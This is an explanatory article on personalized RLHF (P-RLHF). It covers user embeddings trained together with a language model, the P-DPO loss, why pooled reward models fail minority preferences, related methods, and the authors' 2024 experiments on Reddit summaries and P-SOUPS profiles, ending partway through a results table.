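# Personalized RLHF (P-RLHF): learning user embeddings from individual human feedback

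## Why a single reward model misrepresents people who disagree

P-RLHF, or personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a method for training a language model on the preferences of identified individuals instead of one pooled preference. Xinyu Li, Zachary Lipton and Liu Leqi proposed it in February 2024 in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, and Ruiyang Zhou became a co-author with the December 2024 revision. The method trains the language model together with a user embedding, a short list of numbers learned for each user. It was a response to standard training on human feedback, which discards the record of who made each choice.

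### From choices to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model on people's choices between its responses. Developers start with a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which is a pretrained model trained further on examples of good answers. The SFT model produces two responses to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. Each choice yields a preference pair, which consists of the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_1$ and the rejected response $y_2$.

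Developers then fit a reward model, which gives any response to a prompt a score $r(x,y)$. To connect scores with choices they mostly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of zero means a coin toss, and a gap of 0.85 means that 70% of choices go to the higher-scoring response. Fitting the reward model means minimizing

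$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)\big]$$

over the dataset, which pushes the scores of preferred responses above those of rejected ones.

In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model $\pi$ so that its responses score highly. Chasing the score alone would go wrong. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and a language model free to drift can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the SFT model:

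$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without the separate reward model. The best possible $\pi$ for this objective has a known form, $\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

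$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is direct preference optimization (DPO). It needs no reinforcement learning, but it still fits a Bradley–Terry model to the same pairs, so pooling different people's preferences affects it in the same way as a reward model.

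### What pooling does to a minority

No symbol in either loss stands for the person who chose. Li and colleagues call the premise behind that omission preference uniformity: for every user $u$,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, u) = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

They find the premise reasonable for factuality and safety, where developers want to recover a standard that people share. They do not find it reasonable for length and writing style, and they offer two lemmas to show what goes wrong.

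Lemma 3.2 concerns the case where $n$ people see the same prompt with the same two responses and $k$ of them pick $y_1$. If $s$ is the score of $y_1$ minus the score of the other response, these votes contribute $-k \log \sigma(s) - (n-k)\log(1-\sigma(s))$ to the loss. This is lowest where $\sigma(s) = k/n$, so the fitted probability of preferring $y_1$ is the share of people who picked it.

Li and colleagues describe this as equivalent to majority voting, which is slightly imprecise because the fitted reward model preserves a 70/30 split. The majority gains most of its advantage later, when developers optimize the language model. If the SFT model produces the two responses equally often, the optimal policy favors the majority's choice by odds of $(0.7/0.3)^{1/\beta}$. That is about 5 to 1 at $\beta = 0.5$ and nearly 4,800 to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$, where the 30% practically never see the answer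 they prefer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent deployments do take a literal majority vote, reducing the judgments on each pair to the majority's label before fitting the reward model, which discards the minority's share.

Lemma 3.3 compares the errors for a majority and a minority group. Let $p$ be the majority's share of the population, and let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities with which majority and minority members prefer $y_1$. The pooled preference is the weighted average $pa + (1-p)b$. It differs from the majority's true preference by $(1-p)|a-b|$ and from the minority's by $p|a-b|$, so the minority's error is larger and grows with $p$.

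If 70% of people always prefer the longer answer and 30% always prefer the shorter one, a single reward model trained on their pooled feedback will estimate that anyone prefers the longer answer with probability 0.7. The true probability is 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority, so the estimate is off by 0.3 for the majority and 0.7 for the minority. With a 90/10 split, the error falls to 0.1 for the majority and rises to 0.9 for the minority.

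### How far the lemmas reach

The proof of Lemma 3.2 assumes that the score gap of each pair can be set independently. This holds if each response appears in only one pair. But if people compare A with B, B with C, and A with C, only two of the three gaps can be set independently, because the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two.

Suppose a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each person is consistent, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and every pair a fitted preference of 0.5, instead of the two thirds given by the lemma. The outcome also depends on which pairs developers collect,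 a weakness that *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates with the same kind of cycle. Without the comparison of A with C, the lemma holds for the two remaining pairs, but the fitted scores imply that 80% of people prefer A to C, when two thirds actually prefer C to A.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gave a more general account two months before P-RLHF appeared. It studied "hidden context", anything that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the identity of the person choosing. It proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled preferences ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that people prefer it to the other responses on offer. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model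 free to give each response any score.

Borda count and majority vote can rank responses differently. In an example from the appendix of Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people rank three responses a, b, c, another 30% rank them b, c, a, and the last 10% rank them c, b, a. Most people prefer a, but everyone ranks b first or second, and b has a Borda count of 0.60 against 0.57 for a. The pooled model therefore scores b higher. Its fitted scores give a probability of about 0.46 that a is preferred to b, although 60% of people prefer a. Lemma 3.2 rules out such a reversal of the majority preference. The lemma and the Borda count result agree when a prompt has only two responses, because ranking by Borda count is then the same as ranking by vote share.

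Majority rule is only one objection to pooling. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that favors broadly acceptable responses and penalizes polarizing ones, and they repeat the classic criticism that it gives bland options an advantage over distinctive ones. For style, blandness may be the more familiar complaint.

A second gap in Lemma 3.2 probably matters more in practice. Most pairs in real preference datasets have one judgment from one person. The vote share is then 1 or 0, so no one is in a minority, and the lemma predicts only that the reward model will agree with the person who labeled the pair. Different people's judgments are instead pooled through the parameters that all pairs share. If 70% of judgments across thousands of different prompts favor the longer answer, a neural network trained on them will learn that length is generally good, and will apply that to people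 who prefer shorter answers too. This could plausibly cause the same harm, but the proof does not cover it.

Shared parameters can also cause errors of their own. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that when a reward model is linear in a fixed set of features, there are populations for which the fitted model scores one response higher even though every person prefers the other.

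Lemma 3.3 holds up better, but under narrower conditions. It needs two groups of unequal size that disagree, because the errors are equal when the groups are the same size and zero when they agree. The first version of the paper stated the lemma for two groups. The December 2024 revision dropped that condition from the statement, but the proof still relies on it, and with three groups the error can be larger for the majority than for a minority. Suppose 60% of people always prefer the longer answer, 20% never do, and 20% prefer it six times in ten. The pooled estimate is 0.72, which is off by 0.28 for the majority but only 0.12 for the moderate minority. Pooling is least accurate for people whose preferences are far from the average, who are often but not always the smaller group.

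The lemma also measures error in probabilities, without accounting for how much harm an error does. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most of them say they would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This saves the majority a few seconds, but a poor student may never learn how to pay for college. Comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not by how much, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of a response from such data, however many comparisons there are.

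*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), from the same month as P-RLHF, found the predicted pattern in a trained reward model. It used GPT-4 to play two groups of users, one wanting answers that an elementary school pupil could follow and the other wanting answers that only a PhD student could. It then trained a single reward model on the mixture and measured how often the model predicted each group's choices. When the groups were equal in size, accuracy was 66.8% for one and 70.4% for the other. At two to one, it was 72.8% for the majority and 48.8% for the minority. At ten to one, it was 71.6% for the majority and 42.0% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

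They also proved that the pooled reward parameters are at least $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))/4D$ away from those that would suit a group $u$. Here $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the population, $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $D$ caps the size of the reward model's features. The same factor $1-\eta(u)$ multiplies the disagreement in Lemma 3.3.

### Remedies available by early 2024

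One answer was to train a separate model for each preference. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) defined six preferences in three opposing pairs: elementary or expert, concise or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly. GPT-4, rather than human annotators, judged responses by one preference at a time, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a copy of a 7-billion-parameter model for each preference. When a user asks for expert, concise and friendly answers, the system averages the weights of the three matching copies. Six copies cover eight combinations, and after the researchers added two more styles, eight copies covered sixteen.

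When crowdworkers judged the comparisons, the merged models won 55.3% of the time on average against the other methods in the study, while standard RLHF won 46.7%. A method that stated the preferences in the prompt during training won 58.7%. But standard RLHF came first when GPT-4 judged only general helpfulness.

The larger difficulty is that someone has to list the preferences before training, and the user has to know which ones to ask for. Jang and colleagues concede that people's tastes may not fit a preset list and may change over time. If a person's past choices show that they like worked examples before definitions, the method doesn't help them unless a model has already been trained for that preference.

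Chakraborty and colleagues kept a single language model and changed its goal. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, first sorts users into groups without labels. It assigns each user to whichever of several reward models best predicts that user's choices, refits each reward model on the users assigned to it, and repeats until the groups settle. It then trains the language model to do as well as possible for whichever group is currently worst off:

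$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})$$

The resulting model beat the starting model in 57.5% of GPT-4's judgments for the elementary group and 60.0% for the expert group. Standard RLHF on a ten-to-one mixture had win rates of 55.1% for the majority and 45.1% for the minority.

That helps the minority, and it relies on people's actual choices instead of a preset list of tastes. But developers must fix the number of groups in advance, and differences within a group disappear just as they did in the full pool. The language model also receives no information about who is asking, so a reader who wants three lines gets the same compromise as one who asks the same question but wants three pages.

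## How P-RLHF learns user embeddings and a language model together

P-RLHF uses one language model for all users and gives it the user embedding as an extra input. Li and colleagues call the function that produces this embedding the user model, and they train it together with the language model on the same comparisons.

### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose user 12 asks why the sky is blue, gets a three-sentence answer and a full-page answer, and picks the short one. P-RLHF records the user's identity along with the usual preference pair, so the data point is $(x, y_1, y_2, u)$, where $x$ is the question, $y_1$ is the short answer, $y_2$ is the long one, and $u = 12$.

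The user model takes the number 12 and returns a few vectors, each the same size as the ones the language model uses for text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. In Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). P-RLHF places user 12's vectors before those for the prompt and the response. The language model then runs as usual. Its computation at each token uses all the earlier vectors, so the probability it gives to the short answer can now depend on the user.

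Vectors placed before the text in this way form a soft prompt. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021), from which P-RLHF takes the technique, used soft prompts to steer a fixed model toward a task. For its largest model, which had 11 billion parameters, a prompt of five vectors held only 20,480 numbers. With that model, soft prompts matched retraining the whole model on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, and even a single vector did well. This is good evidence that a few vectors can redirect a large model, but weaker evidence that they can adapt it to one person, because each task came with a full labeled dataset and a user may supply only a few dozen choices.

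The language model computes the probability of each answer given the user's vectors. A fixed copy of the SFT model computes baseline probabilities for the same two answers without those vectors. The loss is small if the language model, given user 12's vectors, favors the short answer over the long one more than the baseline does. Otherwise, the gradient of the loss changes both the language model's weights, which all users share, and user 12's vectors.

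Lester and colleagues trained only the prompt. P-RLHF trains the user embeddings and the language model together, which lets the model learn to respond to differences between users that it would otherwise ignore. But each user's embedding works only with the weights it was trained with, so a developer who moves to a newer base model has to learn every user's embedding again.

The learned vectors are also unlikely to be interpretable. Li and colleagues initialize each user's vectors with the embeddings of random vocabulary words, because this made training converge faster than starting from random numbers. Training then adjusts the vectors to reduce the loss, and they need not end up near any word's embedding. Lester and colleagues could make little sense of the prompts they learned, apart from traces of the words they had started from.

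### Identifiers and text about the user

In February 2024, the user model's only information about a person was an identifier, and the embedding was a single vector. Li and colleagues argued that an identifier was the least personal information a system could use. A service can assign one automatically from a login name or an IP address, though an IP address is a poor choice because people in the same household can share one and would then share an embedding. They also noted that the public human preference datasets they could find contained no information about annotators except identifiers.

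By December the single vector had become ten, which gives the embedding more room to express a preference, and the user model had gained a second input. Some services do hold text about their users, such as a self-description or a note on how the assistant should behave. The December version therefore splits the user embedding in two:

- The implicit embedding comes from the identifier. It starts out knowing nothing and picks up a person's preferences from that person's choices.
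- The explicit embedding comes from the text. It is simply the language model's ordinary token embedding of that text, so it needs no new parameters for each person.

P-RLHF puts both the user's text information and the embedding learned from their choices in front of the prompt. Using both makes sense because people can state some of their preferences and not others. User 12 may have written "I'm a nurse, please be accurate" and never mentioned length, but the model can learn a preference for short answers from user 12's choices. The text also gives the model information about users who have made no choices yet.

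### Three assumptions about how users differ

The explicit embedding comes directly from the text, but the implicit one requires an assumption about how different people's preferences relate. Li and colleagues offer three such assumptions. In the formulas below, $e_u$ is the implicit embedding of user $u$, known users are numbered 1 to $m$, and $u = 0$ stands for anyone without a known identifier.

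The uniform model gives everyone the same embedding:

$$e_u = e \quad \text{for all } u$$

When all users share one embedding, P-RLHF relies on preference uniformity, the assumption in standard RLHF that all users have the same preferences. The shared embedding can be empty, in which case the language model receives only the text. Standard RLHF is therefore a special case of P-RLHF.

The individualized model gives each person a private correction to a shared starting point:

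$$e_0 = \text{generic embedding}, \qquad e_u = e_0 + o_u \quad \text{for } u = 1, \dots, m$$

Here $e_0$ is meant to represent what users have in common, such as a preference for accurate and safe answers, and the offset $o_u$ represents what is specific to user $u$. All comparisons in the dataset are used to train $e_0$, but only user $u$'s own comparisons are used to train $o_u$.

The cluster-based model builds every embedding out of the same $K$ ingredients:

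$$e_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, v_k$$

All users share the embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_K$, and each user has only $K$ personal weights. If user 12's weights are 1 for $v_3$ and 0 for the rest, user 12 belongs to cluster 3. The name comes from this special case. In general, the weights can combine the shared embeddings freely, so two users can both prefer brevity but differ on tone.

The idea of sharing ingredients comes from research on crowdsourcing with unreliable workers. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed describing each worker by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the worker gives each label for each possible correct label. Estimating this table takes many labels, but most workers on open platforms do only a few tasks. In *Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing*, Imamura, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) therefore grouped workers into a small number of clusters, each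 with one shared matrix that is estimated from the labels of all its workers.

Imamura and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated workers and 1,000 yes-or-no tasks. When each worker labeled only two or ten tasks, the method with one matrix per worker did barely better than chance, while the clustered method stayed accurate. With 100 labels per worker, both did well. The simulation favored clustering because it included only two types of worker, honest and adversarial. But in general, pooling similar people helps most when each of them has provided little data.

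P-RLHF uses the same structure as the crowdsourcing methods, but for a different purpose. Crowdsourcing tasks have a correct label, so a worker's deviation from it is an error that the method should cancel out. Style preferences have no correct label, so P-RLHF is designed to learn how each user differs.

### What each user costs

With ten vectors of 4,096 numbers each, one embedding for Llama 3 8B has 40,960 numbers. For 1,500 users plus the generic one, the individualized model learns $1{,}501 \times 40{,}960$ numbers, or about 61 million. The cluster-based model with $K = 10$ learns ten shared embeddings (409,600 numbers) and ten weights for each of the 1,501 users (15,010 numbers). The total is about 425,000, or 145 times fewer.

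The cluster-based model achieves this through a low-rank approximation. Picture a table with one row for each user and 40,960 columns. The individualized model fills in every cell freely. The cluster-based model writes the table as the product of two thin ones, a table of weights with $K$ columns and a table of shared embeddings with $K$ rows:

$$E = WV, \qquad E \in \mathbb{R}^{1501 \times 40960}, \quad W \in \mathbb{R}^{1501 \times 10}, \quad V \in \mathbb{R}^{10 \times 40960}$$

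A product like this has rank at most ten, so all 1,501 rows are mixtures of the same ten vectors. If people's preferences vary in only a few ways, this restriction loses little information. If no mixture of the ten can represent someone's taste, that person gets the nearest available one. The developer also has to guess a good value of $K$ before training.

The 61 million numbers in the table of users are less than one percent of the language model's 8 billion weights, but developers often train only a small part of the model. For one of their experiments, Li and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. They used matrices of rank 8. If a developer attached matrices of that rank to the query and value matrices in each layer of Llama 3 8B, a common placement, they would contain about 3.4 million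 numbers. The table of users would be about 18 times the size of the trainable part of the language model. For a million users, the individualized table would need 41 billion numbers, about five times the size of the language model, while the cluster-based model would need about 10 million.

Storage is probably a smaller problem than the lack of data from each person. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, so a person who has made 20 choices has supplied at most 20 bits to determine 40,960 numbers. The shared starting point $e_0$ helps, since a person whose offset has barely moved still has a sensible embedding. The cluster-based model has to determine only ten numbers from the same 20 choices.

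### The P-DPO loss

P-DPO is the version of P-RLHF that trains the language model directly on preference pairs, as DPO does. For each comparison it computes how far the language model has moved toward the preferred response, relative to the SFT model, when it receives the embedding of user $u$:

$$\Delta_u = \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x, u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x, u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

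It then computes the same quantity with the generic embedding in place of the personal one, and calls for both to be high:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{P-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha \log \sigma(\beta \Delta_u) + (1-\alpha) \log \sigma(\beta \Delta_0)\big]$$

The term with $\Delta_u$ rewards the model for predicting this user's choice. The term with $\Delta_0$ uses the same choice without the user's identity, so across the dataset it amounts to DPO on pooled data. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms, and Li and colleagues mostly set it to 0.5. If the user model is uniform with an empty embedding, the two terms are identical and the loss equals the DPO loss.

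For user 12's choice of the short answer, suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and the gap $\Delta_u$ with user 12's embedding is 2. The odds of the short answer against the long one are then $e^2$, or about 7.4, times what they were in the SFT model. With the generic embedding, the gap $\Delta_0$ is −1, because most other users like long answers. The user-specific loss is $-\log \sigma(1) \approx 0.313$ and the generic loss is $-\log \sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.974$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the total is about 0.644.

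The generic term contributes most of that total and most of the gradient. Each term's gradient is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong choice, which is 0.27 for the user-specific term and 0.62 for the generic one. This comparison therefore pulls the generic embedding toward short answers more than twice as hard as it pulls user 12's own. The next user who picks a long answer pulls the generic embedding back the other way. If 70% of choices favor the long answer, the generic term does best by predicting 0.7, and its average loss can't fall below about 0.61. The user-specific loss can approach zero when each person chooses consistently.

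The loss needs the generic-user term, even though that term is bound to fail for user 12, because nothing else determines the generic embedding. At $\alpha = 1$ the term disappears, and the whole loss goes to fitting known individuals. In the individualized model, a developer could then add any vector to $e_0$ and subtract it from every offset without changing the loss or any known user's embedding $e_0 + o_u$, so training can't favor a good $e_0$ over a useless one. In the cluster-based model, the generic user's weights would receive no training. Li and colleagues saw the effect when they trained an individualized model at $\alpha = 1$ and its accuracy for people outside the training data fluctuated wildly from one stage of training to another.

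At the other extreme, $\alpha = 0$, no comparison ever reaches the personal offsets and everyone stays close to where they started.

When there is text about the user, both terms include it, and the generic term omits only the user identifier. This trains the language model to respond to a user based on a description alone, as it must for new users.

DPO isn't essential to any of this. Li and colleagues note that the same recipe works for any loss that turns the language model's probabilities for two responses into a single number: compute it once with the personal embedding, once with the generic one, and take the weighted sum. Their example is IPO, identity preference optimization, which pushes the gap toward a fixed target instead of as high as possible. (Anyone implementing it should take the formula from elsewhere, because their appendix prints ratios of logarithms where IPO has logarithms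 of ratios.)

### The version with a reward model

Developers who prefer the older route, with a separate reward model, can personalize that instead. The reward becomes $r(x, y, u)$, a score for how much user $u$ would like response $y$, and the loss has the same two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,u) - r(x,y_2,u)\big) + (1-\alpha) \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,u_0) - r(x,y_2,u_0)\big)\big]$$

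where $u_0$ stands for the absence of user information.

A reward model is usually a language model with a linear head, a final layer that computes the score as the dot product of the network's last internal vector $h(x,y)$ and a list of weights. Li and colleagues describe two ways to add a user embedding $e_u$ to this model. The embedding can be a soft prompt, as in P-DPO, with all users sharing the same head, or it can serve as the head's weights, so that $r(x,y,u) = e_u \cdot h(x,y)$.

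A personal head takes much less compute than a soft prompt, because the network processes a response once and can then score it for any number of users with one multiplication each. With a soft prompt, the network has to process the response again for every user. But a soft prompt can change how the network processes the response, while a personal head can only reweight features that the network computed without any information about the user.

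The choice also changes what the cluster-based model assumes. With a personal head, the reward works out as

$$r(x,y,u) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, \big(v_k \cdot h(x,y)\big)$$

so each user's reward is a weighted sum of $K$ shared rewards. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, later built a method on this form. A soft prompt offers no such guarantee, since the network does not respond to its input in straight lines. The midpoint between an embedding that produces short answers and one that produces long answers need not produce medium ones.

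Once trained, the reward model can personalize answers in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, an ordinary language model writes N responses and the system returns the one that scores highest for the user. This requires no further training, but each reply takes N times as much computation to generate, and user 12 can't get a three-sentence answer unless the language model happens to write one. Policy optimization instead uses reinforcement learning to train a personalized language model against the personalized reward.

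### What a newcomer gets

P-DPO learns offsets and weights only for seen users, the people whose choices were in the training data. It gives a new user the generic embedding plus the embedding of any text they have provided. Without text, a new user gets roughly what pooled DPO would have given, so someone who likes short answers gets responses fitted to the majority, who prefer longer ones.

P-DPO learns user embeddings only through gradient steps, so a newcomer does not get one just by using the service. If the newcomer picks the short answer 50 times in a row, the system can store those choices, but someone still has to add an entry for the newcomer to the user model and train it. A seen user whose tastes have shifted since training also needs further training to update their embedding.

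To add a new user, a developer could hold the language model and the shared embeddings fixed and fit only the new user's parameters, 40,960 numbers in the individualized model or ten in the cluster-based one. Li and colleagues don't include this step, but Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) do in *PAL*. They also model each person as a mixture of $K$ shared prototypes, with nonnegative weights that sum to one, and for a new user they fit only these weights. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise infer a new user's mixture of shared rewards from only ten responses.

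*CoPL* (2025) computes a new user's embedding without any training. It finds earlier users who liked the same responses as the new user and averages their embeddings, giving more weight to those who agree more closely. This is fast, but it requires new users to judge responses that earlier users have also judged. Freshly generated responses have no earlier judgments, so a service would probably have to show each new user a fixed set of examples first.

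## What the authors' own experiments found in 2024

Li and colleagues first tested P-RLHF on real people's choices, where user embeddings performed only slightly better than pooling everyone's feedback. The largest gains they reported later in 2024 came from simulated users with opposite preferences.

### Real choices between summaries

The February 2024 experiment used summaries of Reddit posts. Long Reddit posts often end with a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had paid workers to compare pairs of summaries of these posts, and their dataset records which worker made each choice. Li and colleagues treated the ten workers who made the most comparisons as seen users. They started from a version of GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, that was already fine-tuned to write summaries.

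The authors measured how often each model predicted which of two summaries an annotator preferred. A prediction counts as correct if training raised the chosen summary's probability, relative to the SFT model, by more than the rejected summary's. Guessing would give 50%. P-DPO predicted 61.33% of the choices of annotators seen in training, and pooled DPO predicted 60.48%. A personalized reward model reached 61.72%, compared with 60.27% for a pooled one.

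The test data held 4,921 comparisons from seen annotators, so each model's accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points. P-DPO's lead of 0.85 points amounts to about 42 more correct choices. Because both models faced the same comparisons, the lead is more certain than if they had been tested on separate sets. Its standard error would be about 0.45 points if the models disagreed on one comparison in ten, and about 0.64 if they disagreed on one in five. The lead could easily be due to chance unless the models agreed nearly all the time.

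P-DPO also did better for unseen annotators, with 61.97% against 60.99%. This gain is slightly larger than the one for seen annotators, and it can't come from personal embeddings, which unseen annotators lack. Chance or the generic embedding may have helped with the seen annotators too, which weakens the evidence that personal embeddings help.

A user embedding can help only where people disagree, and these annotators may have disagreed too little for it to matter, a question researchers later studied. Li and colleagues presented this version at R2-FM, a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR 2024. They stated in the abstract that the personalized models outperformed the non-personalized ones.

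The December 2024 version leaves these results out. By then, the NeurIPS 2024 conference website also listed an abstract by Li and colleagues, without naming a workshop or track. As of January 2026, the preprint's record showed no later venue.

### Annotators with simulated tastes

For the December version, Li and colleagues kept the Reddit posts and their summaries but replaced the annotators' choices with a rule based on summary length. They randomly assigned 70% of the annotators to always prefer the longer summary and the other 30% to always prefer the shorter one. They trained on comparisons from the ten most active annotators, seven of whom had been assigned to prefer longer summaries and three to prefer shorter ones.

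Pooled DPO now failed the minority, as the lemmas imply. It correctly predicted only 25.10% of their choices, much worse than guessing, while P-DPO correctly predicted 94.35%. Across all ten annotators, P-DPO's accuracy was 91.04% and pooled DPO's was 58.91%.

This is good evidence that the mechanism of joint training works. The training data didn't indicate that there were two groups or that length divided them, yet the model learned each annotator's group from their choices. But this is an easy case, because each annotator's preference is binary and perfectly consistent, and the ten annotators were the ones with the most data.

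For unseen annotators, P-DPO's generic embedding did no better than pooled DPO, scoring 55.34% against 55.37%. Both scores are low. If these annotators' comparisons also split 70/30, always guessing the longer summary would be right about 70% of the time, so neither method had learned the majority's preference well.

Li and colleagues then varied one part of the method at a time. The table gives accuracy in percent.

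| Model | Ten seen annotators | The three who want short summaries | Unseen annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO | 58.91 | 25.10 | 55.37 |
| P-DPO, ten vectors per user, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 91.04 | 94.35 | 55.34 |
| One vector per user | 88.78 | 94.15 | 54.92 |
| $\alpha = 1$ (no generic-user term) | 93.54 | 95.23 | 54.87 |
| No shared starting point $e_0$ | 88.88 | 91.96 | 54.77 |
| Cluster-based, $K = 2$ | 72.79 | 51.24 | 55.01 |

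Cutting the embedding from ten vectors to one lowered accuracy only slightly, which makes sense when there is only one fact to store. Removing the generic-user term raised accuracy for seen annotators by 2.5 points. Accuracy for unseen annotators looks normal in the table, but it fluctuated widely during training in this setting. Without the shared starting point, the model learned more slowly and its final accuracy was about two points lower.

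Oddly, the model did worse with two clusters than with five, where it did about as well as the individualized version. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the flexibility that more clusters allow, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the data contain exactly two tastes and two shared embeddings are enough to represent them. More likely, training failed to find the right grouping. With two clusters, accuracy for the three minority annotators averaged 51.24% with a standard error of 9.30 points, so the model was much more accurate for some of them than for others. Accuracy also rose much more slowly than with five clusters. A developer who guessed the true number of groups would have had worse results here than one who guessed too high.

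Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 40 most active annotators. The individualized version scored 92.97% and the cluster-based version with $K = 5$ scored 91.74%, compared with 54.91% for pooled DPO. Having four times as many users did not hurt performance, though there were still only two kinds of preference to learn.

### Why some users got empty summaries

Besides testing how well the models predicted annotators' choices, Li and colleagues had them write summaries of 50 posts. For the seven annotators who preferred longer summaries, P-DPO wrote longer ones than pooled DPO did. For the other three, it stopped immediately, and its summaries averaged zero words.

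Li and colleagues derive this as the optimal behavior for such users, and they take it as a sign that P-DPO had fully captured the preference. The result follows from the formula for the best possible language model under the RLHF objective, which gives for any two responses

$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_2 \mid x)} \; e^{(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

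A simulated user who wants brevity picks the shorter response with probability 1. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of 1 only in the limit where the gap between the two rewards is infinite. In that limit, every response loses all its probability to any shorter one, so the empty response ends up with all the probability as long as the SFT model gave it any. A larger $\beta$ doesn't prevent this, because the finite penalty for leaving the SFT model can't offset an infinite reward gap.

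The derivation is sound, but it describes the simulated rule, not a real reader. Someone who picks the shorter of two summaries still wants a summary and would reject a blank page if offered one. The rule cannot express "short, but long enough to be useful". The headline accuracy of 94.35% does not reveal this problem because it measures how well the model ranks existing summaries, which a model can do almost perfectly while still writing summaries that nobody would want.

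One post came from a student who had fallen behind on credits and had a geometry final the next day. The SFT model summarized it in one sentence. For several annotators who preferred longer summaries, P-DPO added details that are not in the post, such as that the student was a high school junior. For annotator 8, it called the student a sophomore, a junior, a senior and a freshman, then kept repeating that the student was a freshman. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries may be incoherent or repetitive because the simulated preferences depended only on length.

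### Six profiles with opposite demands

The second experiment used more varied preferences. It reused GPT-4's judgments from the Personalized Soups (P-SOUPS) dataset and treated each of the six preferences as one user. P-DPO received only each user's ID number and choices, without a description of the preference.

The SFT model was Tulu-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. After training, each model answered 50 new instructions for each user, and GPT-4 judged the answers according to that user's true preference. The table shows P-DPO's win rates as percentages.

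| User's preference | Against the SFT model | Against pooled DPO | Against the SFT model told the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 91.67 | 95.92 | 73.47 |
| Expert | 86.36 | 86.67 | 74.42 |
| Concise | 100.00 | 100.00 | 90.48 |
| Thorough | 59.57 | 63.04 | 48.00 |
| Friendly | 96.00 | 100.00 | 59.09 |
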